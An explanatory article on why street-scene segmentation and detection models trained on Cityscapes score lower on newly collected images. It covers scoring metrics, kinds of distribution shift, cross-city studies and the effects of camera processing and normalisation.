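# How street-scene vision models trained on Cityscapes perform on newly collected images

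## Cityscapes, its scoring and the ways new footage differs

Cityscapes is a public collection of street photographs from 50 cities, most of them German, with labels for what each part of a photograph shows. Researchers train computer vision models on it and rank them by their scores on it. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the collection, and new papers still use it as a standard test ten years later. Models trained on Cityscapes usually score lower on self-collected data, meaning images that users take with their own cameras along their own routes. What the drop means depends on what the Cityscapes images have in common and exactly what the score measures.

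### Semantic segmentation

The main task on Cityscapes is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. It does not separate one car from the next, so two parked cars whose outlines touch form a single "car" region.

A network for this job usually has two parts. The backbone, which somebody has already trained on a large stock of other images, turns the photograph into a grid of numerical features. A decoder turns those features into a score for each class at each pixel, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, the software compares the probabilities with the ground truth, the labels that count as correct, and computes a loss:

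loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p_i(y_i)

Here N is the number of labelled pixels, y_i is the correct class of pixel i, and p_i(y_i) is the probability the network gives to that class. A confident mistake raises the loss more than a hesitant one. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats with other images. After training, each pixel gets the class with the highest probability.

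*Cross-Stage Attention Propagation for Efficient Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a paper on lightweight networks, uses a fairly typical recipe of 160,000 training steps, each on eight crops of 1024 × 1024 pixels. With 2,975 training images, that is about 430 crops per photograph. With this much repetition, a network can easily learn patterns specific to Cityscapes. Most teams vary the images to counter that. *FoR-Net* (2026) uses random scaling, cropping and horizontal flipping, which change the size and position of objects but leave the colours and light as the camera recorded them.

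Some recent systems freeze the backbone. In its strongest segmentation set-up, *DINOv3* (2025) trains only a decoder of 927 million parameters on top of a frozen backbone of 7 billion. The labelled photographs therefore do not change the features learned in the much broader pretraining.

### The making of Cityscapes

Cordts and colleagues drove through the 50 cities over several months in spring, summer and autumn and recorded several hundred thousand frames. The cities are in Germany and neighbouring countries. The team avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought such weather needed specialised methods and datasets. All the footage is from daytime, according to the Cityscapes *dataset overview*.

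All the Cityscapes footage came from one type of camera, a stereo pair mounted behind the windscreen with lenses 22 cm apart and two-megapixel sensors running at 17 frames a second. The team recalibrated the pair on site before each recording session. The published images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels.

The sensors record brightness at 16 bits, far more levels than an ordinary image file holds, and the team compressed this to the usual 8 bits with a logarithmic curve tuned separately for each image. Cordts and colleagues concede that the results are "less realistic, but visually more pleasing", and they chose this approach because annotators found such images easier to label. All the models in the original study used these 8-bit versions. A dashcam or a phone applies its own processing, which is not designed for annotators, so even a photograph of the same street on the same day would look different.

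The team picked 5,000 images by hand from 27 of the cities for detailed labeling, looking for variety in objects, background and layout. Annotators drew polygons around everything in each image, working from the most distant objects to the nearest, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Another 20,000 images, from the remaining 23 cities, have rough labels that took under seven minutes each and are used only as extra training data.

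The finely annotated Cityscapes images show busy scenes because they were picked by hand. They average 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles each, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI, an older dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. If someone films an ordinary drive and labels every hundredth frame, the counts will probably be closer to KITTI's.

The annotators labeled 30 classes, but the benchmark excludes those that are too rare, leaving 19. Six of these are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and two are for people (rider for anyone on a bicycle or similar device, and person for everyone else). The other eleven are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Pixels outside these 19 classes do not affect the score.

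The Cityscapes team split the 5,000 images with detailed labels into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They put all of a city's images in the same group and balanced the groups by city size, location within the region (west to east and north to south) and time of year. The test labels are secret, so researchers have to upload their predictions to a server to get a test score. Most studies therefore use the validation images. They usually report the performance lost on new footage as the drop, which is the validation score minus the score on the new images, in percentage points.

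That starting point can be slightly too high. Cordts and colleagues, for instance, trained their own baseline until its validation score stopped rising. Choosing a stopping point or settings this way fits the model slightly to those 500 images, so part of a small drop on new images may reflect only the loss of that advantage.

### IoU, mIoU and recall

The standard score for one class is intersection over union, or IoU. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* defines it as

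IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of that class that the model labelled correctly, FN (false negatives) the number it missed, and FP (false positives) the number it claimed for the class by mistake. Suppose a model gets 80 person pixels right, misses 10, and paints 10 pixels of wall as person. Its IoU for person is 80 / (80 + 10 + 10), or 80%.

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), which leaves out false positives. Here it is 80 / 90, or 89%. Recall is more lenient than IoU and easy to inflate, since a model that labels the whole image "road" has a road recall of 100%. Cordts and colleagues reported their own first trials on other datasets as average recall, so those figures should not be compared with IoU scores.

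The benchmark sums pixel counts over the whole test set before computing each class's IoU, so a bus that fills half an image affects the score far more than a bus on the horizon. In a small self-collected set, the score for a rare class may therefore rest on two or three close-up objects. If the class never appears, its IoU is undefined, or zero if the model wrongly labels even one pixel as that class.

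Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of IoU over the 19 classes, so a class that covers a fraction of a percent of all pixels counts as much as one that covers a third. In a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues ignored the test image and predicted, at each pixel position, the label most common there in the training set. Road IoU was 80.0%, but thirteen classes scored zero and the mean was 10.1%.

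Gains in mIoU on the benchmark also average over classes that improved by very different amounts. An early network, FCN-8s, had an mIoU of 65.3% on the test images, while GEELY-ATC-SEG, an entry near the top of the ranking eight years later, had 86.7%. The IoU for road rose only from 97.4% to 98.9%, while truck rose from 35.3% to 86.9%. Truck, bus and train together account for more than a third of the gain in the mean. Losses on new footage can also be uneven. A model can lose ten points of mIoU and still segment the road surface almost as well as before, or lose only a few points because one safety-relevant class has collapsed. If the IoU for rider falls from 80% to 23% and the other classes don't change, the mean falls by three points.

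An error a few pixels wide can also halve the score of a thin object such as a lamp post, while barely changing the score of a large surface. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of 16 and enlarged them again, road still scored 97.8% against the originals, but pole scored only 50.9%.

### Where the best scores stand

By November 2024, scores near the top of the official Cityscapes leaderboard were close together, with GEELY-ATC-SEG at 86.7% on the test images, VLTSeg at 86.4% and InternImage-H at 86.1%. InternImage-H also scored 87.0% on the validation images. More modest networks from 2026 score lower. *Reload-Mamba* (2026) describes a compact model that scores 83.2% on validation, and the model in *FoR-Net* reaches 80.5%, in a comparison where older networks with the same backbone range from 77.2% to 80.8%. So a user who trains a mid-sized network on Cityscapes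 today should expect a score of roughly 80% before any drop on new images.

Some leading entries were trained on more than Cityscapes. InternImage-H started from weights pretrained on 427 million images. It was then trained for 80,000 steps on a worldwide street-scene dataset, followed by another 80,000 on Cityscapes. A small drop in such a model's score on new footage would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model trained only on Cityscapes would perform there.

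Test procedure also affects the score. Many teams run the network on several enlarged and reduced copies of each image and average the results, which tends to raise the score. *Reload-Mamba* warns that Cityscapes results are highly sensitive to crop size, training split, extra data and this multi-scale testing. Published scores from two different papers are therefore a poor basis for computing a drop, because both scores have to come from the same weights and the same procedure.

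### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians distinguish three forms, according to which part of the relation between the image x and its correct labels y has changed.

- Changed images (covariate shift): the distribution of x changes, while the rule that leads from an image to its correct labels stays the same. A wet road at dusk is still road. It just looks unlike any road in the training set, as does a dry road through a cheaper lens.
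- Changed class frequencies (label shift, or prior probability shift): the mix of y changes, while each class looks as it did before. Suburban streets have fewer pedestrians and more greenery than a city centre. The camera can do this as well: Cordts and colleagues found far more sky in CamVid, a dataset from Cambridge, because its cameras had a taller field of view.
- Changed class definitions (concept shift): the same pixels now have a different correct answer. Cityscapes counts a pickup as a truck, a driver behind the window as part of the car, and tram tracks set into a street as road. Another team may decide otherwise on every one of these.

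A change in how often a class appears can change its IoU a lot, even when the model is just as good at telling that class from everything else. For example, a model might find 90% of person pixels and wrongly mark 0.1% of other pixels as person. In a million pixels of which 10,000 show people, it gets 9,000 right, misses 1,000 and wrongly marks 990 others, for an IoU of 82%. On emptier streets, with 1,000 person pixels in the million, the same error rates give 900 right, 100 missed and 999 wrongly marked, so the IoU falls to 45% while recall stays at 90%.

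Changed definitions can lower the score of a model that has made no mistake by its own training labels. The classes then need to be merged or relabelled before scoring, because better training will not help. Most people mean changed images when they say a model "does not generalise", and this is probably where the model itself is most often at fault. Real footage tends to mix all three changes. A new camera in a new country alters the look of the images, the traffic in them and, if a new team does the labelling, the definitions. A drop in mIoU alone does not show which of these changes caused it.

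### Why an unseen city is not yet new footage

Each city falls into only one of the three groups, so a validation score measures performance on streets the model was not trained on. It doesn't reliably predict performance in any new city, because the validation images closely resemble the training images. Both sets were taken in the same seasons, with the same type of camera behind the same kind of windscreen, and had their brightness tuned image by image in the same way. The same project labelled both sets using the same definitions. They differ only in location, and all the cities are in one corner of Europe.

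Cordts and colleagues checked how much the remaining differences matter. They trained a network on the 500 validation images and scored it on subsets of the test images at the extremes of city size, east-west and north-south location, and time of year. City size and geography changed the score by less than 1.5 points, but the late-year images scored 3.8 points better than the whole test set. The team suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, and used outside temperature as a stand-in for cloud. Images from cold days scored 4.5 points better, and images from warm days 0.9 points worse. Training on only one of the two conditions improved the score on that condition but not on the balanced set.

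Temperature is a rough proxy, and the network was an early one trained on few images, so the exact figures are of limited use today. The ordering is still informative, because even in a dataset that excluded bad weather and darkness, ordinary variation in daylight changed the score more than a change of city did. The test included no places like Mumbai or Phoenix, so the small effect of geography can't be assumed to hold there.

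### Datasets that stand in for new footage

Labelling one's own images is slow, so most of the evidence comes from other teams' labelled collections. Five of them recur:

- BDD100K holds dashcam images from the United States in varied weather and at different times of day, with 7,000 training and 1,000 validation images for segmentation.
- IDD, the India Driving Dataset, covers Indian roads, and IDD's *leader board* ranks models on 26 classes instead of 19.
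- Mapillary Vistas has 25,000 high-resolution street-level images from around the world.
- ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, consists of street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night.
- WildDash gathers frames from many countries that its makers chose for being hard on vision software, with hazards such as glare, a dirty windscreen or a distorting lens.

The basic test is to train a model on one dataset, freeze it and score it on the others. *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this test with BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and two synthetic datasets, scored on the 19 classes they share with Cityscapes. Researchers call the aim domain generalisation, which means training only on the source data so that the model works in settings that data doesn't cover.

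*Semantic Prism* (2026) describes a strict test. It runs its Cityscapes-trained model unchanged on all 406 ACDC validation images and uses the ACDC labels only for scoring. Both datasets are scored with the same output size, label mapping and code, without multi-scale averaging, so differences in procedure don't contribute to the drop in score. The test does not separate the effect of weather from that of camera and route, because ACDC images differ from Cityscapes images in all three.

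## How far scores fall in other cities

The earliest test of a Cityscapes model on other footage went well. Cordts and colleagues took an FCN-8s network trained on Cityscapes and ran it, with no further training, on CamVid and on two sets of KITTI images that different groups had labelled. They chose a version trained on half-size images because it suited those datasets better. On Cityscapes itself, that version had a test mIoU of 61.9%. For each of the other datasets they kept to the scoring already in use there, which gave these figures for average recall, in percent:

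| Test images | Cityscapes model | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 72.6 | 62.9 |
| KITTI, first set of labels | 70.9 | 61.6 |
| KITTI, second set of labels | 81.2 | 82.2 |

The earlier results came from methods specialised for those datasets, yet the Cityscapes model scored higher in two comparisons and nearly as high in the third. The amount of training data is a likely reason. At the time, CamVid and KITTI each had roughly 700 labelled frames from a single city, while the Cityscapes model was trained on 3,475 images from many cities.

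However, these figures do not show how far the score fell, because average recall counts a mislabeled pixel only against the class it really belongs to. If that class is large, the error barely lowers the average. Suppose an image has 300,000 road pixels and 20,000 sidewalk pixels, and a model finds all the sidewalk but also labels 20,000 road pixels as sidewalk. Its average recall over the two classes is 97%, but its mean IoU is 72%, because half of the pixels it labels as sidewalk are road.

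Cordts and colleagues also compared their model with other models on the same images, but they did not compare its results with its own average recall on Cityscapes, so the comparison can't show whether its score dropped. The new locations, Karlsruhe and Cambridge, were not very different from the cities in Cityscapes.

### Four cities on Street View

A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *No More Discrimination*, tested a Cityscapes model on places much farther from the Cityscapes cities and scored it by mIoU. They downloaded Google Street View photographs, 1280 × 647 pixels in size, from randomly chosen places in Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei. Fifteen people with image-processing experience labelled 100 images per city, using 13 of the 19 Cityscapes classes and leaving out wall, fence, pole, terrain, truck and train.

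The network, a dilated FCN (a relative of FCN-8s whose filters cover a wider area), scored 64.6% on Cityscapes images, which the study lists under Frankfurt. It scored 39.2% in Tokyo, 38.5% in Rio, 38.2% in Rome and 35.1% in Taipei, drops of 25.4 to 29.5 points. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the 64.6% averages over the same 13 classes as the new-city scores. If it covers all 19, the real drops are probably larger, because the six missing classes include some, such as truck, that networks of that period scored poorly on.

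The IoU for each class, in percent, was as follows:

| Class | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 88.1 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Building | 83.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Road | 77.7 | 69.0 | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| Vegetation | 78.9 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 60.3 |
| Car | 67.2 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Bus | 30.4 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| Person | 21.6 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 10.9 |
| Sidewalk | 21.9 | 31.8 | 26.7 | 20.9 |
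| Rider | 10.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Bicycle | 0.6 | 3.4 | 33.8 | 5.2 |
| Motorcycle | 6.1 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| Traffic sign | 10.7 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Traffic light | 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 |

Small and thin objects pull the mean down most. Without the last five classes in the table, the mean for Rome would be 58.7% instead of 38.2%. Scores for large surfaces fell too. There are no class-by-class Cityscapes scores for this network, but FCN-8s scored 97.4% for road on the Cityscapes test images. Using that as a rough baseline, road scores fell by 16 to 28 points. The low sidewalk scores suggest that the network often confused road and sidewalk, which would matter for determining where a car may drive.

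### Distance, scooters and shop signs

Chen and colleagues' results do not support the trend they saw, that scores fall more in cities farther from Frankfurt. Rome is only about 1,000 km from Frankfurt but scored slightly below Tokyo and Rio, which are both more than 9,000 km away. Tokyo, Rio and Taipei are all between 9,300 and 9,600 km from Frankfurt, too similar in distance to reveal a trend among themselves, and Taipei scored lowest of the three but is not the farthest. With only 100 images per city, a gap of one point or less could also be chance.

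The study attributes the drop to differences in how streets look. Taipei, for instance, has many signboards and shop signs on its buildings and many scooters on its roads, and both are uncommon in Frankfurt. But these differences do not explain why Taipei came last. Its IoU for motorcycle, the class that covers scooters, was the highest of the four cities, and its IoU for buildings was higher than Tokyo's. The motorcycle score may be high partly because false alarms lower the IoU less where scooters are common. Taipei fell behind Tokyo mainly on person and bicycle, each of which scored more than 28 points lower. Together, these two classes lower Taipei's mean by 4.4 points relative to Tokyo's, slightly more than the whole gap between the two cities.

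The four cities' scores are also much closer to one another than to Frankfurt's. They span 4.1 points, and even the highest is 25.4 points below the Cityscapes score. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from something all four cities share. They all lie outside the region that Cityscapes covers, but they also share the Street View camera, Google's image processing and a new team of annotators. Street View images of Frankfurt, labeled by the same team, would have separated the effect of the city from the effects of the camera, processing and annotators.

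### Splitting the drop with a local reference

To find out how well any model could do in each city, and not just how far scores drop there, Chen and colleagues trained a local reference for each one. They split the 100 labelled images into ten groups, fine-tuned the Cityscapes network on nine of them for 2,000 steps and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test, then averaged the results.

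With a local reference, the drop splits into two parts:

H − U = (R − U) + (H − R)

H is the score on Cityscapes, U is the unchanged model's score in the new city, and R is the local reference's score there. The drop, H − U, is the sum of R − U, the points recovered by using local labels, and H − R, the points by which the reference still falls short of the Cityscapes score. For Taipei, the drop of 29.5 points splits into 11.3 points recovered and 18.2 points remaining.

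| City | Unchanged model (%) | Local reference (%) | Drop (points) | Recovered (points) | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 38.2 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 49.1 | 26.1 | 10.6 | 15.5 |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 46.4 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 18.2 |

The part of the drop that fine-tuning recovered shows where the original model was at fault. In Taipei, the IoU for motorcycle rose from 15.3% to 47.8%, which alone contributes 2.5 of the 11.3 points recovered. Building rose from 76.0% to 87.7%. The network learned a good deal about the city's scooters and façades from 90 local images, so the local causes that the study names seem to matter for these classes. But it also learned how Street View images look and how the new annotators drew their outlines, so not all of the 11.3 points come from learning about Taipei itself.

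The 18.2 remaining points mix at least four things:

- **Harder scenes.** If the people in the Taipei images are few or far away, any model will score lower on them. Person reached only 23.4% even after fine-tuning.
- **Image quality.** A Street View image of this size has about 40% as many pixels as a Cityscapes image, so distant objects have less detail.
- **Labels.** The annotators took their class definitions from Cityscapes, but a different team may still draw boundaries and settle doubtful cases in its own way.
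- **Too few local labels.** Ninety images are a small training set. At the study's batch size of 16, the network saw each of them about 350 times in 2,000 steps, which invites memorising.

The shortage of labels is clear in the rare classes. Fine-tuning in Rome lowered the IoU for bus from 30.4% to 10.6%, which took 1.5 points off the city's mean. The IoU for traffic lights fell to zero in both Rome and Rio. The network has little to learn from when a class appears in only a few of the 100 images, and testing on ten images at a time also makes the score for that class erratic.

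For these reasons, a raw drop does not measure model failure. The full 29.5 points include the effects of distant pedestrians, coarser images and another team's labelling habits, while the 11.3 points leave out mistakes that a better-trained local model would not make. The avoidable part lies somewhere between the two figures, and a user can estimate it more closely with a better local reference.

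### Later networks on the same images

The same four cities became a standard test, and later networks scored much higher on it. *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations* (Barbato, Michieli and colleagues, 2021) lists a newer network that was also trained without images from the four cities. It scored 51.0% in Rome, 48.9% in Rio, 47.8% in Tokyo and 46.3% in Taipei, between 8.6 and 12.8 points above the 2017 model. Rome now comes first, as the distance theory would predict, but Rio, the farthest city, comes second. The ranking evidently depends on the network as well as the city.

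Without any local training, the newer network scored about the same in Taipei as the fine-tuned network from 2017, both overall (46.3% against 46.4%) and on motorcycle (47.9% against 47.8%). In Rome it scored 46.3% for bus, against 10.6% for the fine-tuned network. The 2017 reference was therefore far below the best score possible on these images. When Barbato and colleagues adapted their network with unlabelled images of Taipei, it reached 50.0%. This means at least 14.9 of the 29.5 points originally lost were avoidable, which reduces the remainder from 18.2 to 14.6.

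A better network usually scores higher both on Cityscapes and abroad, so a higher score abroad does not necessarily mean a smaller drop. Comparing the network on the same images with a local model, trained with labels from the new setting, avoids this problem. Barbato and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, called mASR. It divides the network's IoU for each class by the local model's IoU, then averages the ratios, so 100% means the network does as well as the local model. Rare classes count as much as common ones, which is an advantage if the reference model is sound. With the 2017 reference model, the ratio for bicycles in Taipei would be 163%, because fine-tuning had lowered the bicycle IoU from 5.2% to 3.2%.

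These networks are old, and newer backbones with much broader pretraining have raised scores on unfamiliar streets further. The newest tests that deliberately change the city mostly cover two related tasks, object detection and route planning.

### Object detection in an unseen city

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. The usual score is average precision (AP), which is high when the detector finds most objects and ranks its correct boxes above its false alarms. Researchers average AP over classes and over several levels of required overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and many call the result mAP.

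*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection in new settings, lists five sources of a drop in scores. Four are in the data: appearance, the mix of classes, the surroundings of objects (including their size and how crowded the scene is) and the rules that annotators follow. The fifth is in the network, whose internal features may no longer separate the classes. The survey also breaks the drop down by stage of detection. Many detectors first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. If the detector proposes no region around a cyclist, it will miss the cyclist however well it classifies. Since a user can't tell from a single mAP what to repair, the survey recommends measuring separately how many objects get a proposal, how well the detector classifies objects when given the true boxes, and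 how accurately it places its own boxes.

*UPRE* (2025) describes a detection method trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K and KITTI, which include highways and parking lots as well as city streets. On average, it beat four earlier methods by 1.4 to 4.5 points of mAP.

The largest recent test is a track of the AI City Challenge 2026, a competition on traffic video. Participants trained detectors on labelled images from one city and submitted them for testing on hidden images from that city and a second one. *DRAFE* (Agbobli, Agorku and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,374 images for training, 2,564 for validation and 14,868 for the hidden test. The ten classes include narrowly defined types of truck, so the scores are not comparable with Cityscapes scores.

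*Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (Kim, 2026) reports an AP of 76.7% on validation images from the training city and 32.7% on a hidden test set that mixes images from that city and a new one. How much of this 44-point fall is due to the new city is unknown, because the server did not score the two cities separately. The hidden images from the training city may also have been harder than the validation images. AP on the hidden test set was 46.9% for large objects and 5.2% for small ones, but small objects are hard to detect in any city, so this gap does not show how much the change of city lowered the scores.

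Kim also found that the validation score was a poor guide to which model to use. Further training on larger images raised the validation AP from 76.7% to 78.9%. On the hidden test, however, that model scored 34.7%, while the original model scored 36.5% when Kim ran it on larger images without further training. The comparison is not clean, because the further-trained model discarded more of its low-confidence boxes before scoring, which probably lowered its score.

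*Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026), by the winning team, reports another sign that a model can overfit to the city it is trained on. A small detector scored 26.7% on the hidden test after one pass through the source city's images and 23.2% after eight. The team's larger models also lost accuracy when trained for more than five passes. Part of the hidden test came from the source city, so the loss in the new city may have been greater than the drop in the overall score.

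Pham and colleagues won with 47.5%, up from the baseline of 23.2%, without using any images of the second city. The runner-up scored 42.8%, and Agbobli and colleagues, who combined three detectors, came sixth of 25 teams with 40.2%. The winning score was more than double the baseline, so a weak model's result is a poor measure of how hard a new city is. But much of the gain came from a larger network, traffic images from other datasets and higher resolution. All of these would probably raise scores in the first city too, so the gain does not measure how much of the loss in the second city the winners recovered.

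### Training in Singapore and testing in Boston

The driving dataset nuScenes allows a more controlled comparison because its cars carried the same set of sensors in Boston and Singapore. Camera and annotation therefore differ much less between the two cities than between Cityscapes and Street View. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nuScenes to build a test called CityTransfer-Bench. They trained one set of models only on three districts of Singapore and another on both cities, then tested both sets in Boston's Seaport district.

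| Result in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mAP (%) | 16.45 | 10.18 |
| Bird's-eye segmentation, mIoU (%) | 76.01 | 43.47 |
| Planning error (m) | 0.871 | 1.045 |
| Collision rate (%) | 0.373 | 0.442 |

Bird's-eye segmentation combines several camera views into a labelled map seen from above, so its scores are not comparable with mIoU on Cityscapes. The planning error is the distance between the path the model plans and the path the recorded car took. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

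Both sets of models were tested on the same Boston images, so harder scenes or stricter labels cannot explain the difference in their scores. This gap, which corresponds to the recovered part in the Taipei calculation, is 32.5 points in segmentation and more than a third of the detection score. Planning was affected less, with an error about 20% higher. This may be because, in any city, a car's path over the next few seconds depends mostly on its current speed and direction.

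Besides including Boston, the reference model's training set was larger, with 28,130 samples against 12,435 from Singapore alone. When Qian and colleagues halved the real training data in another experiment, detection fell by 0.6 points and segmentation by 2.1, which suggests that the amount of data matters less than the city. This is only a rough check, because the models in that experiment were also trained with artificial images, which may have made these drops smaller. The reference model may also have been trained on some of the test images, which would make the gap too wide. Qian and colleagues call the test set held-out, but they also say that it covers all Boston scenes and that the reference model was trained on the full dataset.

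The artificial images also hint at why scores fall. Qian and colleagues had a generative model redraw street layouts in the visual style of Boston, then trained on those images before training on the real Singapore ones. This raised the segmentation score in Boston from 43.5% to 50.8%, compared with 46.1% when descriptions of Singapore set the style. Boston's look therefore accounts for only 4.7 points of the 32.5-point gap. Either the generated images capture that look imperfectly, or much of the gap comes from things such as road layout and traffic.

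### Planning in a new city

*RoCA* (2025) tests how planning models transfer between the same two cities, in both directions. When trained on Boston and tested on Singapore, SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images, had an error of 0.544 m and a collision rate of 0.114%. Adding the study's module lowered these to 0.492 m and 0.096%. The module also cut the collision rate of another planner, VAD-T, by more than half, although neither version had trained on Singapore.

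These comparisons are between planners in the same city, so they show that part of the risk in Singapore was avoidable, but not how much the planners' performance dropped when they moved to a new city. Some of the trouble probably arises because people drive on the left in Singapore, which a model trained in Boston has had no chance to learn.

Some scores cannot measure how much performance drops in a new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moves planners from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh and rates, among other things, how realistic their driving is. The realism scores depend on the city, so the paper warns against comparing them across cities. It instead compares an unchanged planner with an adapted one in the same city, where the adapted planner did substantially better.

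Scores do not always fall on new footage. *ForeDrive* (2026) reports on a planner trained on another driving dataset, NAVSIM, and tested on nuScenes without further training. Its error was 0.48 m, against 0.78 m for a rival model trained on nuScenes. The two models differ in design, so a better design may have outweighed the disadvantage of unfamiliar images. NAVSIM also includes Boston and Singapore, where nuScenes was recorded, so the test recordings were new but came from cities in the planner's training data.

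## Colour, exposure, shadow and darkness

The Street View photographs of Rome and Taipei came from a different camera with its own image processing, so part of the drop in performance there may be due to the camera and processing rather than the cities themselves. A different camera can change every pixel value in an image of the same street, as can strong sun, fog and nightfall.

### From light to pixel values

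A camera turns light into pixel values in three main steps, and cameras differ in all three. The first is exposure. The sensor's reading at a pixel is roughly

E = min(k · t · L, 1)

where L is the light arriving from the scene, t is the exposure time, k covers the lens opening and the amplification, and 1 is the most the sensor can record. Everything brighter than that limit comes out as the same white.

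The second step is white balance. The camera multiplies the red, green and blue readings by separate factors, so that a grey wall looks grey both in bluish shade and under orange street lamps. Most cameras set these factors automatically, and two cameras in the same street may set them differently.

The third step is tone compression, which squeezes the sensor's wide range of readings into the values from 0 to 255. Cityscapes used a logarithmic curve for this, tuned image by image. A curve of this kind can be written as

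v = 255 · log(1 + aE) / log(1 + a)

where a larger a lifts the dark parts of the image more. Ordinary cameras use something closer to a power curve, v = 255 · E^(1/2.2). The two curves react differently to the same mistake in exposure. If half as much light arrives, the logarithmic curve subtracts about the same amount from every pixel that is not very dark (about 25 when a is 1,000). The power curve multiplies every pixel by 0.73, which takes much more from bright pixels than from dark ones.

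### Stored averages at the input

Before the first layer, many networks shift and scale each colour channel:

z = (v − m) / s

m is the channel's average over the training images, and s is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Both stay fixed after training. *Performance Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Leipnitz, Strutz and Jokisch, 2019) gives the averages for the Cityscapes training images as 73 for red, 83 for green and 72 for blue. These images are dark, and footage from another camera can easily be brighter.

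Suppose the average green value of the new footage is 120 instead of 83, and the Cityscapes standard deviation is 50. If the new camera adds 37 to every green value, each normalised value rises by 37/50 = 0.74. A pixel of average brightness that used to enter the network as 0 now enters as 0.74, a value that belonged to clearly brighter surfaces during training.

If the camera instead multiplies every green value by 120/83, or about 1.45, the spread grows as well. Green values of 33 and 133, one standard deviation below and above the Cityscapes average, are normalized to −1 and +1. In the new footage, the same two pixels have values of 48 and 192, which are normalized to −0.7 and +2.2.

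A user can correct this by recomputing m and s on the new footage. With m = 120 and s = 72, the two pixels enter the network as −1 and +1 again. But this correction is right only if the camera caused the change. Footage with more open sky also has a higher average, and subtracting that average gives the road lower input values than it had in training.

The exact constants used in training matter less than one might expect. The first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, so it can absorb any fixed shift and scale:

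w · (v − m)/s + c = (w/s) · v + (c − w·m/s)

The trouble comes when v changes after training.

### Normalisation inside the network

Many networks repeat the same operation in their deeper layers, in a form called batch normalisation:

BN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the output of one filter, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both, which it uses at test time. A network trained on Cityscapes therefore stores Cityscapes averages in each of these layers.

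Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Dataset Collaborative Learning for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, trained the same small network separately on Cityscapes, BDD100K and CamVid and compared the results layer by layer. The filter weights had similar distributions, but the stored means and variances differed, even between Cityscapes and BDD100K, which use the same classes. This difference affected the results when the team trained one network on both datasets. The network scored 62.1% on Cityscapes and 53.3% on BDD100K with shared batch normalisation, and 68.6% and 58.9% with separate normalisation layers for each dataset.

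Users can also recompute the stored averages for new footage by running the network over the new images and replacing the old mean and variance of each filter's output with the new ones. This requires no labels and leaves the weights unchanged. When Wang and colleagues did this on KITTI, their Cityscapes network's score rose from 51.4% to 54.7%. Three other networks, trained on BDD100K as well as Cityscapes, gained between 2.1 and 6.6 points. This is a mild form of domain adaptation, because the averages came from the KITTI images themselves, although the team classifies it as generalisation to unknown settings.

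These normalisation layers may explain only a small part of a large drop. The Cityscapes network scored 37.0% on BDD100K, which is American dashcam footage, while the same network trained on BDD100K scored 53.9%. Wang and colleagues then kept the Cityscapes filters and trained only new normalisation layers, using BDD100K's labels. This raised the score to 40.3%, closing 3.3 points of the 16.9-point gap. Retraining the filters as well raised it to 51.2%, so most of the shortfall on this footage came from the filters.

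Recomputing the stored normalisation averages has no effect on a network that doesn't store any. Many newer backbones are transformers, which mostly use layer normalisation. This method computes the mean and variance from the current image, across all channels at each position.

### Instance normalisation and whitening

Instance normalisation also works from the image at hand, but it takes the mean and variance of each channel across all positions. A uniform change of brightness and contrast then cancels out. If every value x becomes ax + b, with a above zero, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so

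(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

The cancellation is exact only for changes of this form. It can't restore detail in areas the sensor recorded as pure white or correct a shadow that covers half the image.

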